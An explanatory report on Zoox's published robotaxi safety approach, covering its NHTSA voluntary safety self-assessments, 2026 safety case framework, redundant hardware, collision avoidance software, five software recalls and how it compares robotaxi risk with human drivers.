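# Zoox's published safety approach and voluntary safety self-assessment

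## What Zoox has published and the federal guidance behind it

Zoox is a robotaxi company in Foster City, California, founded in 2014 and owned by Amazon. Its electric vehicle has four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The two ends are alike, so it can leave a parking space in the opposite direction without turning round. Zoox first showed the vehicle to the public in December 2020. The company also tests its driving system in retrofitted Toyota Highlander hybrids, with human drivers monitoring the software. In July 2026 it had 105 robotaxis on public roads, according to a recall report filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Paid rides began in Las Vegas in the week of 12 August 2026, as Axios reported in *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), after NHTSA exempted the vehicle from rules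 requiring human controls.

No federal standard specifies how well an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the driving, must drive. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) cover the vehicle and its equipment, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. NHTSA can investigate defects and pursue recalls once a vehicle is on the road. The developer largely decides whether a driverless vehicle is safe enough to start carrying people, and the public learns about that decision mostly from what the developer chooses to publish. Zoox published safety reports in 2018 and 2021, a report on operations, and, in August 2026, a description of its safety case. The 2018 and 2021 reports are part of a federal programme of voluntary disclosure.

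### The voluntary safety self-assessment

The programme began in a stricter form. The U.S. Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, announced a 15-point "Safety Assessment" for automated vehicles on 20 September 2016 in *U.S. DOT Issues Federal Policy for Safe Testing and Deployment* (2016). NHTSA meant to ask each developer for a letter to its Office of the Chief Counsel. For each of the 15 areas, a company official would mark "meets", "does not meet" or "not applicable" and add a name, title, signature and date. NHTSA wanted the letter at least four months before road testing of a new feature began, and a new letter after any significant update, such as software that let the vehicle drive faster or on other kinds of road. The agency also warned that it might make the reporting mandatory through a later rule. The reporting had to wait for clearance under the Paperwork Reduction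 Act, which governs federal requests for information, and NHTSA replaced the policy within a year.

The replacement, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, came out in September 2017 and is still the agency's guidance. It turned the letter to the regulator into a public document, the voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA), in which a developer describes how it handles twelve safety elements:

1. System safety: an engineering process with hazard analysis, backups for malfunctions and software testing.
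2. Operational design domain (ODD): the roads, areas, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive.
3. Object and event detection and response: noticing and reacting to road users, obstacles, emergency vehicles and work zones.
4. Fallback: reaching a "minimal risk condition", for instance a stop outside the traffic lane, when something fails.
5. Validation methods: simulation, test tracks and road tests.
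6. Human machine interface: communication with occupants, remote staff and people outside the vehicle.
7. Vehicle cybersecurity.
8. Crashworthiness: protection of occupants, and compatibility with other vehicles in a crash.
9. Post-crash behaviour: returning to a safe state after a crash, for instance by cutting power.
10. Data recording: enough information to reconstruct a crash.
11. Consumer education and training, which includes training for the company's own staff.
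12. Federal, state and local laws.

NHTSA dropped privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification from the 2016 list. It explained on its web page *Automated Driving Systems* that these were partly speculative and lay outside its authority. It also narrowed the data element to crash reconstruction, because companies worried about handing over proprietary information.

NHTSA has also dropped "does not meet" from its suggested acknowledgements for each element. The two that remain are that the company considered the element during development or that the element does not apply. This smaller change matters more to anyone reading a VSSA today, because a developer that thought about cybersecurity only briefly can give the same answer as one that thought hard about it.

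NHTSA states in the guidance that it has no mechanism to compel a company to file a VSSA, that companies need not delay testing or deployment for one, and that assessments "are not subject to Federal approval." It asks companies to be concise and to leave out confidential business information. NHTSA's sample, the *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template*, deals with crashworthiness in an imaginary vehicle similar to Zoox's, with four seats and federal exemptions. The template calls for a "summary of benchmarks for testing" and a summary of crash simulations and physical tests, but not for their results, and it sets no benchmark itself.

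NHTSA estimates that a VSSA takes about 600 hours to write. The agency links to the documents from its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page, which notes that a listing is not an endorsement. In August 2026 the page listed 26 companies, including Zoox, and another nine whose links NHTSA had removed because they no longer worked, including Uber, Lyft and Argo AI. When NHTSA renewed the programme's paperwork in *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025), it expected four responses, down from 20.

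### The 2018 report, Mark Rosekind and "Prevent and Protect"

Zoox submitted its first safety assessment, *Safety Innovation at Zoox: Setting the Bar for Safety in Autonomous Mobility*, to NHTSA in December 2018. Mark Rosekind, the company's chief safety officer, was one of its authors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Self-Driving Startup Zoox Inc. Sends Safety Report to Regulator* (2018). Rosekind had been a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and then head of NHTSA when it introduced the safety assessment in its 2016 policy. He therefore knew what regulators wanted to read, though NHTSA does not review these assessments.

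At the time, Zoox planned to open its robotaxi service in 2020, and Rosekind told Bloomberg Law that an updated report would follow nearer the launch. The 2018 report dealt mainly with the company's safety philosophy and its Highlander test fleet, because the purpose-built vehicle was still two years from its public debut. According to the recap in the second report, Zoox (2021), the first report covered the cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar, and set out the aim of leaving no single point of failure. It also described a sequence of tests that runs from simulation to a laboratory rig named LabBot, then to closed tracks and private roads, and finally to public roads with human operators on board.

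Zoox calls its philosophy "Prevent and Protect". It analyses possible hazards and tries to remove them before they cause a crash, and it equips the vehicle to limit the harm if a crash happens anyway. Rosekind contrasted this with a century of "reactive" car safety, in which makers and regulators waited for deaths before looking for a remedy. The Department of Transportation had already drawn the same contrast in 2016, when it described its own policy as a move from reactive to proactive.

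As NHTSA's administrator, Rosekind said in 2016 that a human choice or error causes 94 percent of US crashes, and he repeats the figure in his letter in the 2021 report. Zoox concludes there that removing these mistakes will save thousands of lives. The figure only partly supports that conclusion, because it doesn't cover the mistakes an automated system might make in place of human ones, which a safety report has to establish.

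### The 2021 report and the documents on operations

Zoox submitted its second report to NHTSA as a VSSA in June 2021, as Axios noted in *The robotaxi era will require a rethinking of vehicle safety* (2021). Aicha Evans, the chief executive, and Jesse Levinson, the co-founder and chief technology officer, signed one introductory letter, and Rosekind signed the other. This report covers the purpose-built vehicle, which Zoox says has more than 100 "safety innovations". It presents nine of them in three groups: driving control, the absence of single points of failure, and rider protection. Driving control and backup systems fall under "prevent", and airbags and seat belts fall under "protect".

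Zoox's report covers hardware and leaves the driving software, the collision avoidance system, the detection of emergency vehicles and the running of the service to later reports. It also does not follow NHTSA's suggested format, which is voluntary and includes an acknowledgement for each of the twelve elements.

Zoox did publish a separate report on one of those subjects, fleet monitoring. A footnote in its 2026 framework refers readers to "Operational Safety", a Zoox Safety Report on the company's safety page, but gives no date. According to the passage the footnote accompanies, Zoox monitors its fleet on public roads, uses what it finds in its software, training and procedures, and may restrict, pause or ground the service if a risk rises above what it accepts.

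Zoox also writes more practical safety guides for police, firefighters and ambulance crews. Its September 2025 robotaxi guide (Zoox, 2025) includes an emergency telephone number and explains how to reach a remote operator through the two-way audio system on the doors. A separate test fleet guide, hosted by the Texas Department of Public Safety, describes training sessions that Zoox has held with local responders in the areas where it drives.

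### The 2026 framework and what a safety case is

Zoox published its Safety Case Framework on 12 August 2026, the same week as the first paid rides. The text has no named authors; CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) reprints it as an article from the company. Qi Hommes, the vice president in charge of system design and mission assurance, explained it to the press.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021), from the self-driving truck developer Aurora, has the same three parts: a claim that the vehicles are acceptably safe, an argument for that claim, and evidence supporting the argument. Applied to Zoox, these parts look roughly like this.

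- The claim is that the robotaxi, within a given ODD, is significantly safer than a human driver.
- The argument is that risk comes from the driving software, from the vehicle and from operations, that Zoox can estimate each and add them up, and that the total meets a target drawn from human crash data.
- The evidence comes from simulations, fault tests, closed-course trials and driving logs.

Laying out the reasoning this way makes it easier to see where it could be wrong. If the engineers have overlooked a hazard, for example, the total is too low, even if the evidence for everything they included is good. A VSSA is organized by topic rather than as a connected argument, so a reader can accept every sentence in it without learning why the company thinks the vehicle is ready, or what result would have made it wait.

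A company may update its VSSA when it likes. Zoox says it updates the safety case before every safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, and allows the change onto public roads only if the estimated risk still meets the target. It calls this decision safety clearance. The phrase "Prevent and Protect" does not appear in the text, but the way Zoox measures risk still reflects both ideas. Avoiding a crash lowers the predicted number of collisions, and a crash that hurts nobody adds nothing to the predicted injuries.

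Zoox has released a framework describing how it builds its safety case, but not the completed case, which would include the evidence and results. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) pointed out that Zoox doesn't state what margin counts as "significantly safer" or what figure its fleet now reaches. Aurora (2021) published a first version of its framework five years before Zoox did, and Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, described its own in *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023).

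### Coverage of the twelve elements

NHTSA's list is a convenient way to check what Zoox has told the public, although Zoox did not write the framework as a VSSA. The entries for the 2018 report are based on Zoox's 2021 recap of it.

| NHTSA element | 2018 report | 2021 report | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | Mentioned | In detail | In detail |
| Operational design domain | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
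| Detection and response | Mentioned | Mentioned | In detail |
| Fallback | Mentioned | In detail | Mentioned |
| Validation methods | In detail | Mentioned | In detail |
| Human machine interface | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Cybersecurity | Not in recap | Missing | Missing |
| Crashworthiness | Mentioned | In detail | Mentioned |
| Post-crash behaviour | Not in recap | Mentioned | Missing |
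| Data recording | Not in recap | Missing | Mentioned (driving logs) |
| Education and training | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned (staff) |
| Laws | Not in recap | Missing | Mentioned |

Cybersecurity is the clearest gap. Neither the 2021 report nor the framework addresses it, although the vehicle has no controls for a passenger to take over and relies on a link to remote staff when it needs help. The entry for the ODD is weaker than it looks because Zoox ties its whole risk estimate to a "target ODD", but the framework does not list the roads, top speed or weather that define it, which NHTSA suggests as a minimum. Without these details, an outsider cannot tell which conditions the estimate covers. The guides for emergency responders provide some of the post-crash information that the framework omits.

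In 2026 NHTSA announced in *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* that it will replace the 2017 guidance chapter by chapter, with a year for public comment. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the first topics as emergency responders, safety management systems, remote assistance and post-crash protocols, and in September it added over-the-air software updates. Several of these topics concern running a fleet more than designing a car, and Zoox's 2018 and 2021 reports contain little about fleet operations.

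## Backup systems, crash protection and collision avoidance

Zoox duplicates the parts that power, steer and stop its robotaxi because nobody inside can compensate if one fails. In an ordinary car, the driver can pull harder on the wheel when the power steering fails, or coast to the kerb when the engine dies. The middle of Zoox's 2021 report covers these backup systems.

### Duplicated hardware

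The robotaxi has two high-voltage batteries and two powertrains, each with its own drive motor. Either battery can run either motor, so the vehicle can still move if one battery and one motor fail. Both ends steer in normal driving, but one end can steer alone. Two electronic control units manage the brakes, and either can control them without the other. A parking brake on a separate system can also stop the vehicle in an emergency.

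Two computers in Zoox's vehicle, the Executive Motion Unit and the Backup Motion Unit, coordinate steering and speed. Each has separate power, can do the job alone and constantly checks the other for failures. Both are part of what Zoox calls the robot monitor, which tracks the condition of hardware, software and firmware across the vehicle.

A fail-safe system reaches a safe state after a fault, while a fail-operational one can also keep working. Zoox says it has built fail-safe responses throughout the vehicle and aspires to be fail-operational "as much as possible". The vehicle's ability to keep operating depends on the fault.

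If one high-voltage battery malfunctions, it disconnects itself from the rest of the system and the other powers everything. Zoox says this causes no loss of function, though the range presumably drops. The robotaxi then finishes its trip or plans another route, and afterwards returns to base for repair. If both batteries fail, or both of the converters that step down their voltage, two 12-volt packs provide enough power to pull over, switch on the hazard lights and open the doors.

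When the robot monitor detects that a dirty or damaged sensor is performing worse, the vehicle can try to clean it. The vehicle can also drive in only one direction, so that it relies less on that sensor, and it can slow down or stop. Zoox doesn't say how far performance must drop before each response, or when the vehicle would stop in its lane instead of finding a better place.

Zoox calls the absence of any single point of failure a "design objective". Its 2021 report contains no measured failure rates. Zoox describes the two motion units as having very high expected uptime and an extremely low likelihood of undetected failure, but gives no figure for either. In the 2026 framework, which CleanTechnica reprints, Zoox adds that it deliberately introduces faults into the software and into test rigs with real hardware, and tests vehicles on closed courses. It uses the resulting estimates to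 calculate its overall risk figure but doesn't publish them. Zoox's claim about redundancy has become more modest. In 2021 it wrote that redundancy lets its vehicles operate safely "no matter what happens on the road", and in 2026 that it preserves "a level of functionality" after a fault.

When NHTSA allowed Zoox to demonstrate the robotaxi on public roads in August 2025, it required the company to report some of the missing measurements (NHTSA, 2025). Each month, Zoox had to report system failures, unplanned disengagements of the ADS, attempts to reach a minimal risk condition, and the miles each vehicle had driven. Dividing failures by miles would give a real failure rate, but NHTSA's letter did not require Zoox to publish the reports.

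### What duplication can and cannot do

To illustrate how much a second unit can help, suppose a brake controller fails once in 10,000 hours of driving (an invented figure, not Zoox's). If a vehicle has two and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million.

If 1% of failures hit both controllers at once, perhaps because water reaches both or because both run firmware with the same bug, then a failure rate of once in 10,000 hours means the vehicle loses both controllers once in a million hours. That is about a hundred times as often as if the controllers failed independently.

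If each unit fails at a rate of λ per hour and a share β of failures hits both, the joint rate is roughly βλ + λ². With these numbers, the shared part, βλ, is a hundred times larger than the independent part, λ². Making each controller ten times more reliable cuts λ² a hundredfold but βλ only tenfold, so the joint rate falls only about tenfold. To lower it further, engineers have to reduce β, for example by giving the two units different designs, suppliers, locations or power. Zoox has given its motion units separate power, but it doesn't say whether they run different software.

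The calculation also assumes that the vehicle detects the first failure within the hour. If a dead backup could go undetected for 1,000 hours, the chance that both units fail during that time is about 1 in 100, or roughly one double failure every 100,000 hours, even without a shared cause. This is why it matters that the motion units check each other.

Duplication protects least against mistakes in the driving software. Two healthy computers running the same program on the same sensor data will make the same wrong prediction, so β, the share of failures that affect both computers, is close to 100% for these mistakes.

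### Rider protection

Carmakers generally design crash protection around the driver and front passenger, whose seats are occupied most often. Zoox's vehicle is symmetrical, with four facing seats that are equally likely to be occupied, and the company wants to protect all four equally. Zoox says it evaluates every seat against the five-star measures of the New Car Assessment Program, in which NHTSA crash-tests a selection of new cars each year and awards up to five stars. The company says it intends to provide "the equivalent" of a five-star rating, which refers to its own evaluation and goal rather than a rating by NHTSA.

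The robotaxi has no dashboard or steering wheel to hold airbags, so Zoox designed new ones. A control unit works out the direction and severity of a crash and chooses which to inflate, and in what order:

- Horseshoe curtain airbags give the frontal airbags a stable surface to press against.
- Frontal airbags drop from the ceiling before each seat, with a pocket between two sections to support the head, neck and chest.
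- Rear airbags inflate behind the headrests at the end of the vehicle that takes the impact, to keep debris out of the cabin.
- Side head airbags drop between the seat and the window.
- Seat side airbags push the seat surface against the rider's body in a high-speed side crash.

The vehicle will not start a trip until every rider has fastened a seat belt. A seat sensor detects the rider, a switch in the buckle registers that the belt is fastened, and an infrared camera looks for a pattern on the webbing to check that the belt is worn correctly, for instance that the chest strap isn't behind the rider's back. If the ADS detects a possible collision, the belts tighten before impact to position riders for the airbags. Riders may not get this early tightening in a crash the ADS fails to anticipate.

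The claim about the belt check is probably the best supported of these. Zoox cites US government figures that belts roughly halve the risk of death and serious injury in front seats, and that more than half of the people killed in crashes were not wearing one. Those figures come from conventional cars, but a vehicle that won't move until everyone has buckled up should still save lives.

The airbags are harder to judge because neither the 2021 report nor the 2026 framework includes crash-test results, such as impact speeds, injury readings from dummies or scores for each seat. Zoox states in the framework that it has tested the robotaxi and verified that it meets or exceeds the applicable federal standards, and that where it has an exemption, it still designs to meet the rule's purpose. Those standards are minimum requirements, so meeting them would not establish five-star performance.

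### The collision checker

Zoox has backup hardware for when parts break, and a separate layer of software, the collision checker, that is meant to catch bad decisions made while the hardware is working. The main system perceives the surroundings, predicts what other road users will do and plans a path. The collision checker then examines that path using its own perception and algorithms, and either lets it go ahead or intervenes. The Next Web called this ability to veto the main system's plan "genuinely unusual".

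The 2026 framework has only one sentence on how the checker works. Zoox's job advertisements give more detail about a Collision Avoidance System, which appears to be the same layer. One advertisement, reposted by Climatebase as *Director Collision Avoidance System*, lists its inputs as lidar, radar, ordinary cameras, long-wave infrared (which picks up heat) and the path planned by the main system. Another, Zoox's *Senior Software Engineer Collision Avoidance System Metrics*, describes software that works on raw sensor data under tight computing limits and combines deep learning with "geometric, interpretable algorithms". A geometric method can detect something solid ahead without recognising what it is, so it is less likely to repeat the main system's mistakes in identifying objects.

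The same advertisement refers to the vehicle's sensor suite, which suggests that both systems use at least some of the same sensors. If so, the checker is more independent in how it processes data than in the data it receives, and mud, glare or smoke could affect both systems at once.

Zoox's *Manager, Motion Planning Collision Avoidance* describes the collision avoidance system's job as detecting and reacting to "imminent collision situations". A Zoox patent by King, Packer and colleagues (2021), *Collision avoidance system with trajectory validation*, describes one possible mechanism. According to the longer abstract in longform.social's *Collision Avoidance System with Trajectory Validation* (2022), the main system sends a secondary system its preferred path and a contingency, such as slowing down. The secondary system checks for possible collisions, consistency with the vehicle's position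 and whether the vehicle can physically follow the path. It uses the preferred path if it is valid and can otherwise switch to the contingency. However, Zoox has not said that its robotaxis work this way.

Zoox also leaves out how close a collision must be before the checker acts, whether it can steer as well as brake, what happens if it breaks down, and how often it intervenes, rightly or wrongly. Wrong interventions matter even if they are rare. To use invented numbers again, a checker that examines ten paths a second runs 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million is a false alarm, the vehicle brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours, and a fleet that drives 1,000 hours a day does so 36 times a day. Zoox could reduce false alarms by making the checker less sensitive, but the checker would then miss more real collisions.

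### Five recalls

Zoox's filings with NHTSA show which problems have affected vehicles on public roads. Each recall is a software update, since Zoox owns every vehicle and has no customers to notify. The vehicle counts in the 2025 recalls include test cars with human drivers, while the 2026 recall covers only robotaxis.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Problem | Final software update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
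| 25E019 | 13 March 2025 | 258 | Unnecessary hard braking | 7 November 2024 |
| 25E029 | 1 May 2025 | 270 | Wrong prediction of a crossing car | 17 April 2025 |
| 25E037 | 22 May 2025 | 270 | Lost track of a person on the ground | 21 May 2025 |
| 25E090 | 22 December 2025 | 332 | Unnecessary lane crossing | 19 December 2025 |
| 26E044 | 8 July 2026 | 105 | Undetected heavy smoke | 15 July 2026 |

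Published counts of Zoox's recalls differ. eWeek's *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls 332 US Vehicles Due to Software Glitch* (2025) called the December recall the third in eight months, which is right for that period but leaves out the March recall. Zoox numbered the December recall 25-04, the fourth of the year. In August 2026, *Zoox, Inc. Safety Recalls*, a website that compiles NHTSA data, listed five recalls in total, the latest being the smoke recall. Its figure of 1,235 affected vehicles adds up the five filings, so it counts many vehicles several times.

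On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, a Zoox test vehicle braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was apparently trying to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test vehicle. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) adds that the excessive braking for cyclists could occur when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk.

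NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24015, that May. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that Zoox's vehicles had contributed to four collisions, two more than Zoox describes in its recall chronology. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Zoox had argued that neither braking problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the likely harm was low. It filed the recall, which it calls voluntary, "in light of NHTSA's position".

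Hard braking also hurt people inside the vehicles. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, summarised TechCrunch's examination of workplace injury records from 2024 and 2025. Zoox's test drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist. Some sudden stops were "nogo" events, in which the autonomous systems shut down completely because of an internal problem. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles driven. A nogo stop is a fail-safe response, but stopping abruptly can still cause harm. The injuries happened in test vehicles, so they don't show how the robotaxi's duplicate hardware would perform.

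On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the problem arose above 40 mph when a car edged out of a driveway and then stopped. The software made an "inaccurately confident" prediction that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane, planned a path based on that prediction and could not react in time. Zoox does not explain in the filing why the prediction was so confident.

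This looks like the kind of error a collision checker is meant to catch. Zoox doesn't mention the checker in the filing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the checker missed the danger or intervened too late.

A month later, on 8 May, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped, empty robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the initial collision. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes the movement to the software's failure to keep detecting a person lying next to the vehicle when it is stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second (about 1 mph). Zoox also describes a separate system that detects impacts and alerts its TeleGuidance staff, and cites it as one reason the risk does not arise at higher speeds. Zoox does not say whether that system registered this impact before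 the robotaxi moved.

On 26 August 2025 a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, partly entered the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December Zoox had found 62 unnecessary lane crossings at or near intersections, none of which caused a collision. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists several causes: the software mislabelled double-parked vehicles, changed routes unexpectedly and made poor attempts to avoid blocking an intersection.

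On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed out with guidance from a TeleGuidance worker. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) leaves the cause field blank, describes the event as the only one of its kind, and reports no injuries. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported that the week before Zoox announced the recall, the top US vehicle safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency workers.

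NHTSA's 2025 letter prohibited operation in heavy smoke but allowed for conditions that a vehicle meets unexpectedly. Such a limit works only if the vehicle, or someone watching it, can detect the smoke.

### Component faults and software errors

Zoox does not attribute any of the five recalls to a broken component, and a second battery or brake controller would not have prevented any of them. The hard braking and the Las Vegas crash involved wrong predictions or an excessive response to another road user. The scooter case was a perception failure, and the smoke case appears to have been one too. The lane crossings combined mistakes in perception, routing and planning.

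The official categories can give the opposite impression. *Zoox, Inc. Safety Recalls* lists all five recalls under "Electrical System". NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) gives the smoke recall a fuller label, which starts with the electrical system but ends with self-driving software.

The recalls are not a fair test of the duplicate hardware, either. If one battery fails and the other takes over as planned, there may be nothing to recall. The absence of recalls involving this hardware could mean that the backups work, or that a fleet of about a hundred robotaxis has not yet had a serious double fault.

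### Zoox's account of its fixes

After the April and May 2025 collisions, Zoox paused all driverless operation. In April it found through simulation that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, so it resumed service on slower roads after two days and everywhere after nine. In May the pause lasted until every vehicle had the new software, 13 days after the collision. Zoox says it tested both updates in simulation and on vehicles, then put them through safety clearance. To address smoke, it first strengthened its procedures for keeping robotaxis away from active fires, then released software to improve detection.

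Owning the whole fleet makes this speed possible. In the first four recalls, Zoox had updated every affected vehicle before it filed.

The evidence that the fixes worked comes mainly from Zoox. The company told NHTSA that neither braking problem had recurred after 28 April 2024, and that neither had ever occurred on a driverless robotaxi. NHTSA closed its investigation partly because Zoox's data showed that the update had resolved the problem. Zoox reported that a November 2025 update for lane crossings fixed only some of the causes, and that another update was needed in December.

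According to the filings, the software in both spring 2025 recalls had been on public roads since August 2024. Zoox found and fixed each flaw within two weeks of a collision, but its tests before release and about eight months of driving had not led it to fix either one.

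## How Zoox calculates risk and compares it with human drivers

Zoox requires every new software version, part or procedure to pass safety clearance before it is used on public roads. The software versions that Zoox later recalled presumably passed it too.

Most of Zoox's risk calculation and comparison with human drivers depends on CIF (collision, injury and fatality). Zoox estimates how many miles its robotaxis would drive, on average, for each collision, injury and death. In the 2026 framework, which CleanTechnica reprints, "injury" starts at level 1 of a standard medical scale, so it includes minor injuries. The victim can be anyone, including a rider, a pedestrian or somebody in another car.

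### From hazards to tests

Zoox starts by listing what could go wrong, and names several standard ways of doing so.

- In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers look for unsafe commands and interactions between software, hardware and people, including those that occur when every part is working.
- In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), they take parts one at a time and work out how each could fail and what would follow.
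- In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident, such as a total loss of braking, and trace back the combinations of faults that could produce it.
- ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety in road vehicles, sets out a process for rating the hazards that malfunctions create and engineering against them.

STPA is the most relevant method to Zoox's recalls, since none involved a broken component. Zoox's job advertisement for a *Senior/Staff Systems Engineer, System Safety* describes staff who use STPA results to choose test scenarios and then estimate the probability of harm.

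### The driving software

Zoox tests the software mainly in simulation. An optimization program searches artificial driving scenes for the conditions in which a collision is most likely, then generates variations on the worst ones. This makes collisions far more common in these simulations than on real roads, so Zoox weights the results by how often its fleet encounters each situation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search finds a scene where a van hides a cyclist, and the robotaxi hits the cyclist in 1 of every 50 simulated variations. If the fleet encounters such a scene twice per million miles, the scene adds 2 × 1/50, or 0.04, collisions per million miles. The software's total risk is the sum of these figures for all the scenes.

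The weights are hardest to estimate for the rarest scenes. Zoox may have no record of an event that happens once in ten million miles, and would then have to get its frequency from another source or guess.

Zoox also replays recorded drives through its newest software, using machine learning to pick out rare and dangerous moments. These scenes are real, but if the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, a recorded cyclist, for example, can't respond to the change unless Zoox replaces the recording with simulated behaviour. Zoox doesn't say whether it does this.

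On closed courses, Zoox stages scenes that are hard for its sensors, difficult to simulate accurately and uncommon in its logs. Finally, test drivers monitor the finished software in the retrofitted Highlanders on public roads. This step tests what the software perceives and predicts better than it tests how the robotaxi moves, because a Highlander steers differently. Zoox wrote in 2021 that four-wheel steering keeps the robotaxi within a few centimetres of its planned path.

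### The vehicle and the people who support it

For the vehicle itself, engineers give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, the ISO 26262 rating of how critical it is. They estimate how often the hardware will fail and how many of those failures the vehicle's self-checks will catch. They also test the design by deliberately introducing faults, and the resulting estimates go into CIF.

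Operations include TeleGuidance, the remote staff who advise the robotaxi. Slides from a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, describe a typical exchange of this kind in the industry. A vehicle encounters a possible construction zone and sends a query, a person confirms that the lane is closed and suggests a path, and the vehicle tries that path while still driving itself. Zoox also leaves all driving decisions to the robotaxi, but it counts human mistakes and faulty tools as sources of risk.

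One way to estimate that risk would be to multiply the number of requests per million miles by the share that receive bad advice and the share of bad advice that leads to a collision. With invented figures of 2,000 requests, bad advice in 1 of 1,000 and a collision after 1 in 100 pieces of bad advice, the result would be 0.02 collisions per million miles. The two shares are hard to measure because a company with good staff sees few errors and fewer crashes.

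Including these errors is a strength of Zoox's method. The safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of rare situations, but wants companies to seriously examine whether it works. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies including Zoox, found that remote assistance raises serious safety concerns.

Zoox adds the three estimates. A sum works if each possible collision is counted in exactly one of them, but real events can involve several. In the smoke incident of June 2026, the software missed the smoke and a TeleGuidance worker then helped the vehicle reverse out. Zoox doesn't explain how it avoids counting such a case twice, or leaving it out because each team expects another to cover it.

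### The human benchmark and the 94 percent claim

The 94% figure for human error that Zoox cited in 2021 comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), which summarizes a survey from 2005 to 2007. Investigators examined 5,470 crashes at the scene and normally gave each one a single "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and the rest were unknown.

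NHTSA warns in the same document that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding of fault. If a driver notices a pedestrian too late on a badly lit road, investigators can assign the critical reason to the driver even though better lighting might have prevented the crash.

About a third of the critical reasons attributed to drivers were decision errors, such as misjudging a gap or wrongly assuming what somebody else would do. A wrong prediction about another car also led to one of Zoox's 2025 recalls.

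The human benchmark in the 2026 framework is a sounder basis for comparison because it is a rate per mile. A robotaxi's own mistakes count against it, whatever share of human crashes it would have avoided. Zoox builds the benchmark from four sources:

- NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) is a national sample of crashes that police reported, from minor damage to deaths.
- NHTSA's Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) is a count of all fatal crashes on US public roads.
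- The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2) recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers with cameras and sensors in their cars, including bumps that never reached the police.
- The Federal Highway Administration's mileage estimates supply the total distance driven, which turns counts of crashes into rates.

Waymo's safety data page cites NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Robotaxi companies have to report much smaller contacts, so comparing their full count with police data makes robotaxis look worse than they are. Correcting for the gap is fair, but it also raises the human crash rate, which makes the target easier to meet. The 32% correction raises the human injury crash rate by nearly half. Waymo applies this correction to its injury benchmark, while Zoox doesn't specify what correction it makes,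 if any.

Zoox then splits the human data by road speed and weights each part by how much of its own driving area has roads of that speed. City streets and fast roads produce different crashes, so this makes the comparison fairer, though other differences may remain. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes on surface streets is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Speed is unlikely to explain all of that threefold gap, and Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. If Zoox applied national rates by speed alone, its target would be too lenient in cities with low crash rates and too strict in cities with high ones.

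### A worked example of safety clearance

All the figures in this example are invented. Human drivers have 4 collisions per million miles on slow roads and 2 per million on faster roads. The robotaxi drives 60% of its miles on slow roads and 40% on faster ones, so the benchmark is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 collisions per million miles, or one every 312,500 miles. If Zoox wants to halve that rate, its target is 1.6 collisions per million miles, or one every 625,000 miles.

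| Collisions per million miles | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Vehicle | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Operations | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Miles per collision | about 833,000 | about 556,000 |
| Target of 625,000 miles | Passes | Fails |

Version B fails even though it would have 44% fewer collisions than human drivers. How strict clearance is therefore depends heavily on the margin Zoox means by "significantly safer", which it has not published.

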